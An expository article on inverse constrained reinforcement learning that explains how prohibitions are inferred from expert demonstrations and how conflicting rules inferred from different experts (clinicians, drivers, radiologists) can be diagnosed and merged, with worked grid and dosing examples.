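# Reconciling conflicting safety rules inferred from different experts' demonstrations

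## How a prohibition is inferred from what an expert does and avoids

In learning from demonstration, a machine learns a task from recordings of people who already do it well. Much of the early work tried to infer what the demonstrators wanted. A newer branch, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, tries to infer what they refuse to do regardless of what they would gain, because people seldom write such limits down. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the example of a friend making toast in someone else's kitchen, who doesn't need to be told not to break the plates, as a household robot would. Research in this branch has mostly used demonstrations from one expert, or from several experts who obey the same rules.

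When experts obey different rules, or only seem to, the prohibitions inferred from their demonstrations conflict, but a system that learns from all of them still has to follow one list. How to settle the conflict depends on the strength of the evidence for each prohibition, which ranges from near proof to almost nothing. The reasons for this range are easiest to see with a single expert.

### States, actions and forbidden pairs

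The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each moment the world is in some state, such as a robot's position on a floor or a patient's blood pressure and current drugs. An agent picks an action and the state changes, possibly partly by chance. The agent then receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert.

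A constrained decision process assigns a cost to each state–action pair and sets a budget for the expected total. If the budget is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the agent may sometimes incur costs as long as the expected total stays within the budget. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) set the budget to zero, which makes the constraint hard, so the agent may never use a pair that has a cost. "Prohibition" here means a hard constraint, defined by a set of forbidden state–action pairs, usually written C. Forbidding a state adds its pairs with every action to C, and forbidding an action adds its pairs with every state. The pairs outside C form the permitted set.

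A prohibition and a large enough penalty can both explain why an expert avoids a state, but an agent that learns the penalty may still enter the state when the alternatives are worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small example. The shortest path to a goal earns a reward of 10 and runs through a certain state, while the next shortest earns 9 and avoids it. The expert always takes the path that earns 9. A prohibition on the state explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5. In a place where the detour earns only 8, the agent with the penalty goes through the state, while the agent with the prohibition still avoids it. For a safety rule, people normally want the second behaviour.

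### Scoring a candidate prohibition

When an expert passes up a better option, that is evidence of a prohibition. Anwar and colleagues illustrate this with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the quick way to the goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator that trains the agent has no lion, so the agent learns to take the lower bridge, while the expert takes the upper one. A learner that knows the reward can infer from the expert's detour that something rules out the lower bridge, without finding out what it is.

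Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this intuition into a calculation, and most later work builds on theirs or measures itself against it. Their method needs a model of the environment without the unknown prohibitions, the reward function, and a set of demonstrations. It assumes that the expert is good but imperfect, so that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. One extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. A trajectory that breaks a prohibition gets probability zero, and the others scale up to fill the gap:

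P(path, given C) = exp(reward of path) / Z(C) if the path avoids C, and 0 otherwise.

Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over every path that the candidate prohibition C permits. The probability of several independent demonstrations under C is the product of their individual probabilities. If all candidate prohibitions are equally plausible beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the most probable C is the one under which the demonstrations were most likely.

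The rewards of the demonstrated paths are fixed, so C can change the product in only two ways. It can make Z(C) smaller, which raises the probability of every path still allowed, or it can rule out a demonstrated path, which makes the product zero. The search therefore looks for the prohibition that removes the most probability from paths the expert could have taken, without ruling out any path the expert did take.

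Trying every combination of states and actions is feasible only for tiny problems. Scobee and Sastry instead consider one state, action or feature of the environment at a time, prohibit whichever candidate removes the most probability, recalculate, and repeat. This greedy procedure always removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best combination of the same number of prohibitions. It stops when the next candidate would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold, which they set at 0.1. They measure fit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how far the predicted distribution of paths lies from the observed one.

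### A shortcut and a corner

In a small example, an expert starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid and must reach the bottom-right cell by moving up, down, left or right. Each move deducts 2 points. Eleven paths reach the goal without visiting any cell twice. The shortest takes two moves, straight through the bottom-middle cell. The expert instead goes up, right, right and down, which takes four moves and leaves four cells unvisited, the bottom-middle cell and the three in the top row.

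| Prohibition under consideration | Paths it removes, out of 11 | Probability of the path the expert took |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.733% |
| Bottom middle cell (the shortcut) | 7 | 94.8% |
| Top middle cell | 7 | 1.736% |
| Top-right corner | 5 | 1.735% |

The bottom middle and top middle cells each lie on seven of the eleven paths, so a simple count would rate them equal, but those paths are not equally probable. Without any prohibition, the two-move route alone carries about 95 per cent of the probability, and the expert did not take it. Forbidding the cell on that route makes the expert's detour the obvious choice. Forbidding the corner changes little, because an expert in a hurry would almost never have gone there anyway. The expert entered neither cell, but avoiding the first is strong evidence of a prohibition, while avoiding the second is close to none.

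Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule gives the right result in this case. Prohibiting the shortcut improves the fit by 4.0, far above the threshold of 0.1, so the procedure adds it to C. In the next round, prohibiting the best remaining candidate, the top middle cell, improves the fit by only 0.05, so the procedure stops with one prohibition.

However, this result depends on how much the expert is assumed to care about efficiency. Suppose the penalty for each move is 1 point instead of 2, which implies an expert who cares less. The system still selects the shortcut first. But such an expert would be expected to wander through the top row occasionally, and the demonstrations never show this, so prohibiting the top middle cell improves the fit by 0.34 in the second round. This gain passes the same threshold, so the system wrongly prohibits a harmless cell, even though the demonstrations have not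 changed.

The same two errors occur in larger experiments. Scobee and Sastry tested their method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. Every prohibition it inferred was real, but it missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so the demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, false prohibitions became common. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot squares. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three unrelated ones.

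False prohibitions in unvisited places still occur in more recent work. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses the same likelihood test in a method for several experts with different preferences. On a six-by-six grid with 20 demonstrations, the method correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it also marked several dry tiles as forbidden only because neither kind of expert had gone there.

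### Why the answer is not unique

More demonstrations help identify what an expert is avoiding, but only up to a point. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) illustrates this with a grid of 25 cells, each either safe or unsafe, which gives 2 to the power 25, or about 33.6 million, possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations prove that the cells they cross are safe, which cuts the number to 256. Chou and colleagues then listed every path that would have been better than the demonstrated one by the expert's objective. If the expert was optimal, each of those paths must contain at least one unsafe cell, which leaves 3 possible sets.

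Further demonstrations cannot distinguish the three sets, because the sets differ over two cells and no task on that grid has a lower-cost path that crosses just one of them. Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit: only the outermost layer of an unsafe region, one step deep, can be shown to be unsafe. Any path that goes further in must first cross that layer, so it is impossible to tell which of the cells on the path made it unsafe. Their argument depends heavily on the expert being optimal. For people driving in a simulator, they relaxed this assumption. They treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than nine-tenths of the cost of the driver's path. Between that threshold and the driver's full cost, the probability that they assigned to a path being unsafe decreased as its cost rose.

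A different ambiguity arises even close to the demonstrations. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone driving through a forest, where the true prohibition is on hitting trees. A car one metre from a tree at full speed will hit it whatever the driver does, so a competent driver avoids that state as well. Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who avoids only the crash and an expert who avoids every state from which a crash is inevitable have the same best policies. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish the two rules, and the learner recovers the larger set of states. That set depends on the vehicle, since better brakes would shrink it. A prohibition inferred from one expert may therefore depend on facts about that expert's equipment that are not true of another expert's.

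Many rules are compatible with the same record, and choosing by likelihood favours the most cautious one, which forbids everything the expert did not do. In the small grid, prohibiting all four unvisited cells raises the probability of the observed path to 100 per cent. Scobee and Sastry point out that this always happens when the method may choose any set of prohibitions. Kim and colleagues explain why more modern learners also tend to favour this rule. During training, these learners usually keep some randomness in their behaviour, so they occasionally visit every reachable state. If the learner visits a state and the expert does not, forbidding that state always makes the two easier to tell apart, whether the state is dangerous or merely out of the way.

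The cautious reading has some merit as a safety measure, because it never permits an action that no expert has tried and does not require anyone to know the reward the expert was pursuing. Its drawback is that the learner can do little except replay what is in the record, which may be a poor plan on a new task. In medicine it may be dangerous, because withholding a treatment can also harm the patient. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also describe the opposite failure: a less restricted learner may seek out states of unknown safety because the expected reward there is high. An inferred rule has to fall somewhere between these extremes, and the demonstrations alone do not determine where.

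Researchers therefore add an assumption, most commonly that there are few prohibitions, so a learner should forbid only what it must to explain the expert's detours. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold to apply this assumption to grids. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of forbidden pairs with a neural network that rates each pair as permitted or not, and they add a penalty for every rating that leans towards "forbidden". The assumption is reasonable, but it may be wrong. A hospital may well have many prohibitions, most of them on things that nobody was tempted to do during the recording.

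Kim and colleagues try to infer more from demonstrations by watching experts perform several tasks under the same prohibitions. A cell that is out of the way for one task may be a shortcut for another, and avoiding it then is evidence that it is prohibited. In the setting where they can prove that the prohibition is uniquely determined, they need as many distinct expert policies as there are state–action pairs, and the prohibition must reduce the expert's reward in each one. A grid with nine cells and four moves would require 36 policies.

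The most recent methods search more directly for the tempting alternatives that the expert avoided. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations to train a model that predicts the effects of actions. They then use the model to generate trajectories that stay near the expert's but earn more reward, and treat these as examples of what the expert must have had a reason to avoid. Nobody has to carry out a dangerous action to obtain them. The method works near the demonstrations, where the learned model is accurate, so it improves the evidence about nearby shortcuts but adds little about regions far from the expert's path.

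### Records that contain exceptions

All of this assumes that the expert never breaks the rule. In Scobee and Sastry's formula, a single demonstration that enters a state rules out a prohibition on that state, however many others avoid it. They list this as a drawback of their method, and it matters a good deal in real records. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) loosens the requirement for settings that involve chance. Its learner estimates both the constraint and how much risk of violating it the expert tolerates. This accounts for violations caused by chance, but not obviously for an expert who makes a mistake or has a good reason to make an exception.

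Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, studied intensive care records of sepsis patients treated with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Typical doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality. Physicians exceeded 0.75 in 2.27 per cent of cases, compared with 7.44 per cent for a policy that a computer had learned without constraints. The gap was wider for sudden changes. Physicians changed the dose by more than 0.75 between two time points in 2.45 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for the learned policy.

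The physicians are clearly avoiding something here, but a strict prohibition on doses above 0.75 contradicts their records about one time in 44. Some of those doses may have been mistakes. Others may have been the right treatment for a patient who was dying anyway, in which case the real rule is more complicated than a maximum dose. Fang and colleagues inferred softer constraints that take each patient's history into account, and the policy they trained under these constraints never gave such doses or made such jumps. This made it stricter than the physicians it had learned from, which could be an improvement or could wrongly restrict treatment for the few patients who needed the drug.

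### Three clinicians and five actions

These uncertainties multiply with more than one expert, and an invented example helps distinguish them. Suppose three clinicians, A, B and C, treat similar patients. For each of five actions, we know how many opportunities each clinician had to take it and how often they did.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
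| Action 2 | 0/20 | 0/20 | 1/20 |
| Action 3 | 0/20 | 9/20 | 8/20 |
| Action 4 | 0/0 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Action 5 | 6/20 | 7/20 | 5/20 |

Under the cautious reading, applied to each clinician separately, A forbids the first four actions, B forbids 1, 2 and 4, and C forbids 1 and 4. One of A's four prohibitions is based on no observations, and B's prohibitions differ from C's because of a single occasion. The table also omits how attractive each action was at the time, which is what distinguished the shortcut from the corner in the small grid.

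A system that assists all three clinicians needs a single list of actions to refuse. It could refuse every action that any of them appears to forbid, or only those that all three appear to forbid. On these figures, the two policies differ on actions 2 and 3. Which of the five actions should the system refuse, and what would we need to know about A, B and C to be confident of the answer?

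## Finding out why the experts' inferred rules differ

Clinicians A, B and C may not really disagree about actions 2 and 3. C may have taken action 2 by mistake, and A may simply prefer another treatment to action 3. Anyone merging the three sets of prohibitions should first find out why they differ, because each cause needs a different response. If the record has a gap, they should collect more data. If a clinician made a mistake, they should leave the rule as it was. If a clinician avoided an action only out of preference, they should not treat that preference as a prohibition.

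Most methods for learning from several experts assume a reason why the experts' rules differ. In a survey, Liu and colleagues sort these methods by whether they assume that the experts pursue different rewards under one shared constraint or that they obey different constraints. The user picks one assumption before the learning starts. Liu and colleagues also note that drivers on an open road differ in skill and in their vehicles, which fits neither assumption well.

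Five causes account for most apparent conflicts:

| Why the inferred rules differ | What to look for in the records |
|---|---|
| No opportunity | Few or no occasions on which the expert could have taken the action |
| Slip | An isolated use among many refusals, far below the rate of experts who allow the action |
| Preference | The expert takes the action once the favoured alternative is missing or clearly worse |
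| Different information or ability | The difference shrinks when the experts have the same facts, skill and equipment |
| Different rule | The expert still refuses when tempted, informed and able |

### Counting the occasions

A never had occasion to take action 4, so A's record would look the same whether A forbids the action or would take it whenever possible. A's entry should therefore be left blank and not count as a vote either way. Liu and colleagues describe learners that can represent this uncertainty by storing a probability distribution over how acceptable each state–action pair is, instead of a yes or no. The distribution stays wide where demonstrations are scarce. In one variant, the user chooses a confidence level, and the learner searches for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. The result also helps the user decide when to stop collecting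 demonstrations.

Even a long run of refusals means little without a comparison rate, which is how often a clinician who allows the action takes it. If that rate is 40 per cent, twenty refusals in a row would occur in about one record in 27,000, so 0/20 is close to proof that the clinician is avoiding something. If the rate is 5 per cent, 36 per cent of records would show twenty refusals, so 0/20 is very weak evidence. The evidence for action 1 is stronger because the three clinicians had 60 occasions between them. At the 5 per cent rate, the chance of no use in all 60 is about 4.6 per cent.

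An occasion should also count only if the expert had some reason to choose the action. The higher-reward alternatives that Zhang and colleagues generate meet this condition, but their main method needs a known reward, which a hospital seldom has. A workable substitute is to count only patients who resemble those to whom the expert's colleagues gave the treatment. If none of A's 20 patients resembled the ones for whom B and C chose action 3, A's count becomes 0/0 instead of 0/20, and the conflict disappears.

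### One use in twenty

C took action 2 once in 20 occasions, while A and B never took it. Either C's rules forbid the action and C slipped, or C allows it and happened to use it only once. If each occasion is independent and C takes the action with probability p, the probability of exactly one use in 20 is

20 × p × (1 − p)^19.

Suppose C slips on 2 per cent of occasions when a rule forbids an action. Then p is 0.02 and the probability of the record is about 0.27. If C allows the action and uses it 40 per cent of the time, the probability is about 0.0005. The record is therefore about 560 times as likely if C forbids the action and slipped as it is if C allows the action. Someone who thought the two explanations equally plausible beforehand should now be 99.8 per cent confident in the prohibition, while someone who thought that only one action in a hundred is forbidden should be about 85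 per cent confident.

The slip rate hardly matters here. Raising it from 2 to 10 per cent leaves the probability at about 0.27. The assumed rate of permitted use matters far more:

| How often C would use action 2 if C allowed it | Probability of exactly one use in 20 | Ratio in favour of a prohibition with a 2% slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0005 | 560 |
| 30% | 0.007 | 40 |
| 20% | 0.058 | 4.7 |
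| 10% | 0.27 | 1.0 |

The 40 per cent figure is close to how often B and C take action 3, but nobody takes action 2 that often. If action 2 is a permitted treatment for an uncommon complication, 10 per cent may be closer, and then C's record doesn't indicate whether C's rule prohibits it. Pooling the three clinicians' records helps somewhat. One use in 60 occasions is about 30 times as likely under a shared prohibition with a 2 per cent slip rate as under a shared 10 per cent rate of permitted use. But pooling assumes that all three follow the same rule, which is in doubt.

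At the original rates, a second use by C in the same 20 occasions would cut the ratio from 560 to 17, and a third would reverse it to about two to one in favour of permission. The circumstances of C's use also matter. If C reversed the action within minutes, it was probably a slip, but if C took it for the one patient with failing kidneys, it may have been a deliberate exception, in which case C's rule has a condition that the count doesn't capture.

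Few constraint-learning methods make this comparison. In Scobee and Sastry's basic method, C's single use would be enough to rule out the prohibition. Zhang and colleagues assume that demonstrators always obey the constraint, and their training objective penalises any constraint that a recorded step breaks. A slip therefore makes their learner more likely to treat the behaviour as permitted, although one step among many has only a small effect.

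### A rule or a habit

The same arithmetic seems at first to explain A's avoidance of action 3. A refused it on all 20 occasions. The probability of this is 0.67 if A's rules forbid the action and A slips 2 per cent of the time, and about 0.00004 if A uses it as freely as B and C do. The ratio is about 18,000, so A almost certainly treats action 3 differently from the other two.

But the calculation compares a prohibition only with B's and C's habits. Suppose A considers action 3 acceptable but prefers another treatment, and so would choose action 3 2 per cent of the time. The probability of A's record is again 0.67, so the ratio is exactly 1. Two hundred more patients of the same sort would not change the ratio, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour for every one of them.

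Inverse constrained reinforcement learning avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known, so whatever the reward does not explain must be a constraint. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. Without constraints, and under a standard model of a slightly random expert, demonstrations determine the reward except for adjustments that never change which behaviour is best. This result fails when a constraint restrains the expert, because the same behaviour could come from an expert who has little wish to go further or from one who badly wants to but obeys the constraint.

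A learner that guesses an expert's reward wrongly can mistake a preference for a prohibition. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) start from a reference controller, a program that steers towards the goal and ignores safety. Their learner treats the expert's departures from that program as safety measures. They acknowledge that if the expert departs for some other reason while still in safe territory, the learner will mark the places the expert skipped as unsafe. The learner would misread A's record in the same way if it assumed that A values treatments as B and C do.

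To separate the two explanations, researchers have to find or create cases where A's favourite treatment is a bad choice. If the patient is allergic to it, or the pharmacy has run out, a clinician who merely prefers it will turn to action 3, while one with a rule against action 3 will not. Old records may contain a few such cases. Otherwise the quickest test is to ask A, although what people say about their rules may not match what they do. With many demonstrators, a learner can also cluster them by preference while assuming that they share the same rules, but the results then depend heavily on that assumption.

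### What the expert knew and could do

Two experts with the same rule may also act differently because one of them knows more. In a study of pretrial release in New York City, UChicago Crime Lab (2024) notes that judges who appear to misjudge the risk that defendants will fail to appear in court may instead be acting on their own preferences, or on facts missing from the data. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which an analyst can identify systematic mistakes from observed decisions, and derives a statistical test for such mistakes. Outside those conditions, the same release decisions may be consistent with either a biased judge or a well-informed one.

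Ability has a more direct effect on inferred prohibitions. Qadri and colleagues proved that a learner recovers the set of states from which the demonstrator could not avoid a crash, which control engineers call a backward reachable tube. Two drivers trying to avoid the same wall can therefore produce different rules if their abilities differ.

Two drivers with the same rule, to avoid hitting a wall, can seem to have different rules because their cars brake differently. A car that travels at speed v and can slow down at rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres, and one that brakes at 5 needs 40. A careful driver of the first car may come within 30 metres of the wall at that speed, while a careful driver of the second never will. A learner that ignores this difference in braking will record a conflict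 over the zone between 25 and 40 metres from the wall.

Qadri and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to steer round a circular obstacle. One version could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. They trained an expert driver for each task, collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, and ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on each version's data. The learned constraints roughly matched the true set of doomed states, which they also calculated for each car. The agile car's forbidden region was close to the obstacle itself, and the sluggish car's was visibly larger.

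How well a rule transfers between cars depends on which car it came from. An agile car that follows the sluggish car's rule avoids places where it would be safe. A sluggish car can use the agile car's rule if the rule forbids little more than the obstacle and the car plans ahead with its own limits in mind. If the sluggish car only checks whether its current state is forbidden, it may drive into a state that only the agile car could escape.

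Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. This would remove the margins that come from weak brakes or slow steering and leave an approximation of the true danger. The idea makes sense if the experts differ only in ability. But if one expert knows of a hazard that the others have never met, keeping only the shared constraints would discard a real prohibition.

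Their proof also shows why ability is hard to separate from preference. It assumes that the expert sometimes visits each state outside the doomed set. If an expert avoids a harmless state out of habit, that assumption fails, and the learner forbids the harmless state along with the fatal ones.

Something similar happens among radiologists. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes a study of more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, in which diagnostic skill accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in missed cases. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that radiologists consider missing a case worse than treating a healthy patient, so the less skilled ones diagnose pneumonia more often to be safe. A learner that watched the less skilled radiologists might infer a rule against sending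 doubtful patients home, when they may be following the same rule as their colleagues but finding more patients doubtful.

In this case, patient outcomes can distinguish a difference in strictness from a difference in skill. If two radiologists were equally skilled, the stricter one would diagnose more patients and miss fewer cases. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients and also misses more cases must therefore be less accurate. Demonstrations alone would not reveal this, because they do not record which patients later turned out to be ill.

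If A still refuses action 3 when A has the same information and skill as B and C, and no good alternative, A probably follows a different rule. The experts may disagree about facts that a trial could settle, or about principle, as psychiatrists sometimes do. More demonstrations would document a disagreement of principle better but would not resolve it.

### Finding the cases where the decision-maker matters

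Checking every action for every pair of experts soon becomes impractical. With hundreds of clinicians who each contribute a few patients, most comparisons rest on almost no data. Lim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance*, instead look for "regions of heterogeneity", which are sets of cases where the decision depends on who makes it.

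Each patient in their data saw only one decision-maker, so nobody can observe what another would have done. Lim and colleagues first train a model to predict the usual decision for a patient with given characteristics. They then subtract the prediction from the actual decision, which is 1 or 0. A clinician whose differences are positive on average takes the action more than colleagues would with the same patients. For a region S and a group of clinicians G, the objective is

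Q(S, G) = average over cases in S of (actual decision − predicted decision) × G,

where G is 1 if the clinician who made the decision belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. For any region, the best group contains everyone whose average difference is positive. The search then looks for the region with the highest score, subject to a minimum size, because tiny regions can score highly by chance.

Assuming their patients are alike, the three clinicians' records can illustrate the score. Together they took action 3 on 17 of 60 occasions, or 28 per cent. B's rate is 17 percentage points above that, C's is 12 above, and A's is 28 below, so the group with the highest score is B and C. Each clinician supplies a third of the cases, which makes the score (0.167 + 0.117)/3, or about 0.094. The score for action 5, which all three use at similar rates, is only 0.017, so the score identifies action 3 as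 the decision that depends on who is treating the patient.

To find a region among many kinds of patient, the algorithm starts with all the cases and sorts the clinicians into those above and below the prediction. It then trains a second model, such as a decision tree, to find the cases where the upper group departs most from the prediction, and keeps only those. It repeats both steps until the region stops changing. To choose the region's size, Lim and colleagues shuffle the clinicians' names many times and pick the size at which the real data stand out most from the shuffled data.

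They applied the method to the first type 2 diabetes drug given to 3,576 patients, using records from 176 group practices. The choice was between metformin, the usual recommendation, and other common drugs. The region contained patients whose eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, was below 71.5. It also contained patients with an eGFR above 98.5 and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, above 0.815. On patients held back from training, the region scored 0.0924, while random regions of the same size averaged 0.0507. The random regions score well above zero partly because a practice with very few patients will differ from the prediction by chance.

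Doctors have traditionally avoided metformin in patients with weak kidneys because they feared a build-up of lactic acid, and they lacked guidance for the worst cases. Some practices may well have been following a prohibition that others had relaxed. In the other part of the region there was no obvious reason to avoid metformin, yet some doctors prescribed it only 78 per cent of the time on average. That looks more like habit, though the method cannot confirm it. Lim and colleagues say the method does not determine whether variation is good or bad.

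Clinicians don't all have to see the same kinds of patient. In the diabetes data, 33 practices had no patients with the relevant kidney results, and the finding applies to the other 143. The method needs the record to include everything that affects both who treats a patient and what they decide. If one practice receives sicker patients and the record omits how sick they are, a difference between patients will look like a difference between practices. Lim and colleagues included the treatment date in their predictions to avoid a similar problem, because metformin became more common over the decade.

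### How much depends on who is judging

A larger dataset gives some idea of how much disagreement comes from stable differences between experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each recording whether a language model's answer to a health question met a stated criterion. Because the physicians rated answers and did not demonstrate treatment choices, their judgements can show why experts disagree about a case, but not how often their prohibitions conflict.

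Physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in all the yes-or-no labels by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4 per cent and the criterion for 15.8 per cent, while the other 81.8 per cent remained at the level of the individual case. A typical physician's approval rate was only six or seven percentage points from the average. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

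The 2.4 per cent measures only consistent leniency or strictness, so it does not show that experts' rules hardly differ. Suppose one physician forbids action X and allows Y, and another does the reverse. They approve equally often, so they do not differ on this measure, although they disagree every time. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to differ on particular criteria, the share due to the criterion alone fell by half. This suggests that part of the variation comes from physicians applying the same criterion differently, which is closer to a difference in rules.

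Missing information had a clearer effect. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had agreed on whether the question was uncertain and why. Raters disagreed on 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4 per cent where the uncertainty lay in medicine itself, and 28.0 per cent where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in the last group as in the first. So it is worth checking whether two experts had the same facts before concluding that they hold different rules. But filling the gaps would not remove most of the disagreement, because these categories explain only about 3.4 per cent of it.

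Some of the remainder may be slips. Nobody in the dataset rated the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not distinguish a physician's settled view from a passing one. They cite a study in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53 per cent of the time. If clinicians are that inconsistent about borderline treatments, the 2 per cent slip rate assumed for C is far too low for such cases. Showing each clinician a few cases twice, some weeks apart, would provide a measured rate to use instead.

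## Learning one shared set of rules or a separate set for each expert

Suppose someone has filled the gaps in the records and measured how often each clinician makes mistakes, and A still avoids action 3 while B and C still use it. There are two possible explanations. All three clinicians may obey the same prohibitions, so action 3 is permitted and A merely dislikes it. Or A may be a different type of expert, with a prohibition that B and C lack. Each explanation has its own family of algorithms, so the choice of algorithm determines how the disagreement over action 3 is resolved, and people often make that choice before noticing the disagreement.

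### Treating every mixture of the experts' behaviour as safe

Most methods for inferring prohibitions require the expert's reward to be known. CoCoRL, introduced by Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, needs only recordings of safe behaviour. It can therefore learn from drivers at a junction who share the same rules about speed and distance but want to turn different ways, even if nobody has written down how much each of them values a fast journey.

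CoCoRL describes each expert by a short list of expected totals, called feature expectations. One feature might be the time spent close behind another car, and another the time spent above the speed limit, with later events counting for less. The method assumes that every unknown constraint is a budget on some weighted sum of these totals. If f(π) is the list for a policy π, constraint j requires

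w_j · f(π) ≤ b_j,

where the learner knows neither the weights w_j nor the budget b_j. It doesn't need to. If two experts both satisfy the inequality, any weighted average of their lists satisfies it too, because the average's weighted sum lies between theirs. The learner can therefore treat every average of the experts' lists as safe. Together these averages form the convex hull of the experts' points. With two features, this is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.

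The algorithm computes each expert's list, builds the hull, and converts the hull's flat sides into linear constraints. A standard constrained learner can then optimize any new reward within those constraints. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull is safe if every demonstrator was safe, even if some were inefficient. They also prove that no larger set has this guarantee, because for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints fits the demonstrations perfectly and makes that policy unsafe.

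In practice the learner has to estimate the lists from a limited number of recordings. According to Lindner and colleagues, it is enough for each expert to supply more than

d × log(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

recordings, where d is the number of features, m the number of constraints and k the number of experts. The discount factor γ sets how quickly later costs lose weight, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding a budget by more than ε. Take five features, three constraints, ten experts, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5 per cent chance of error. The largest possible total cost is then 10. Keeping the overshoot below 1 takes about 160 recordings per expert, and keeping it below 0.1 takes about 16,000. The formula is a worst case, but it suggests that the guarantee is weakest for rare events with small budgets, which include many of the things people most want to forbid.

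Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on ten-by-ten grids in which the rules limited how often an agent could visit certain cells. All its policies were safe, and their reward approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. Methods that inferred a reward for each expert and averaged the results were unsafe, as were methods that learned a single penalty for all the experts. Lindner and colleagues prove that a suitable shared penalty may not exist even when the learner knows both experts' rewards. In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from demonstrations of only left and right turns and then had to drive straight on. It did so safely but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and the car switched to a default controller that stopped before the junction.

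CoCoRL's safety proof fails if the experts obey different rules. Suppose clinician A keeps drug X to an average of 3 units per patient and sets no limit on drug Y, while clinician B keeps Y to an average of 3 and sets no limit on X. A's patients receive 2 units of X and 6 of Y on average, and B's receive 6 of X and 2 of Y. The midpoint of these averages, 4 units of each drug, is in their convex hull, so CoCoRL would treat it as safe although it breaks both clinicians' rules.

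Slips do less damage. If the features are the rates at which the three clinicians took each of the five actions, the hull rules out actions 1 and 4, which nobody took. It allows action 2 on up to 5 per cent of occasions, which was C's rate after one slip, and action 3 on up to 45 per cent, which was B's rate. The hull also sets minimum rates. The system would have to take action 5 at least 25 per cent of the time, because no clinician took it less often. This would at least stop it from withholding the treatment altogether.

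Lindner and colleagues name the assumption that demonstrators are safe as a main limitation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the related assumption that at least one of several demonstrators is optimal, but it infers rewards rather than constraints.

### One constraint for many tasks

Kim and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward for each task, which allows it to go beyond what the experts did. They set the problem up as a game between a group of policies, one for each task, and an opponent that chooses the constraint. Each candidate constraint c gives every state–action pair a rating between −1 and 1, where higher means more forbidden. The learner first discards every candidate under which any expert's expected total is above zero. It then trains a policy for each task to earn as much as possible under the current constraint. The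 opponent responds with the candidate that maximises

sum over tasks of [J(learner's policy, c) − J(expert's policy, c)],

where J is the expected total rating. In other words, it picks the constraint that the learner's policies break most and the experts' policies break least. The two sides take turns, and the learner keeps the constraint that does best on held-out data. Each task has its own multiplier for the strength of the constraint, which avoids the difficulty with a single shared penalty.

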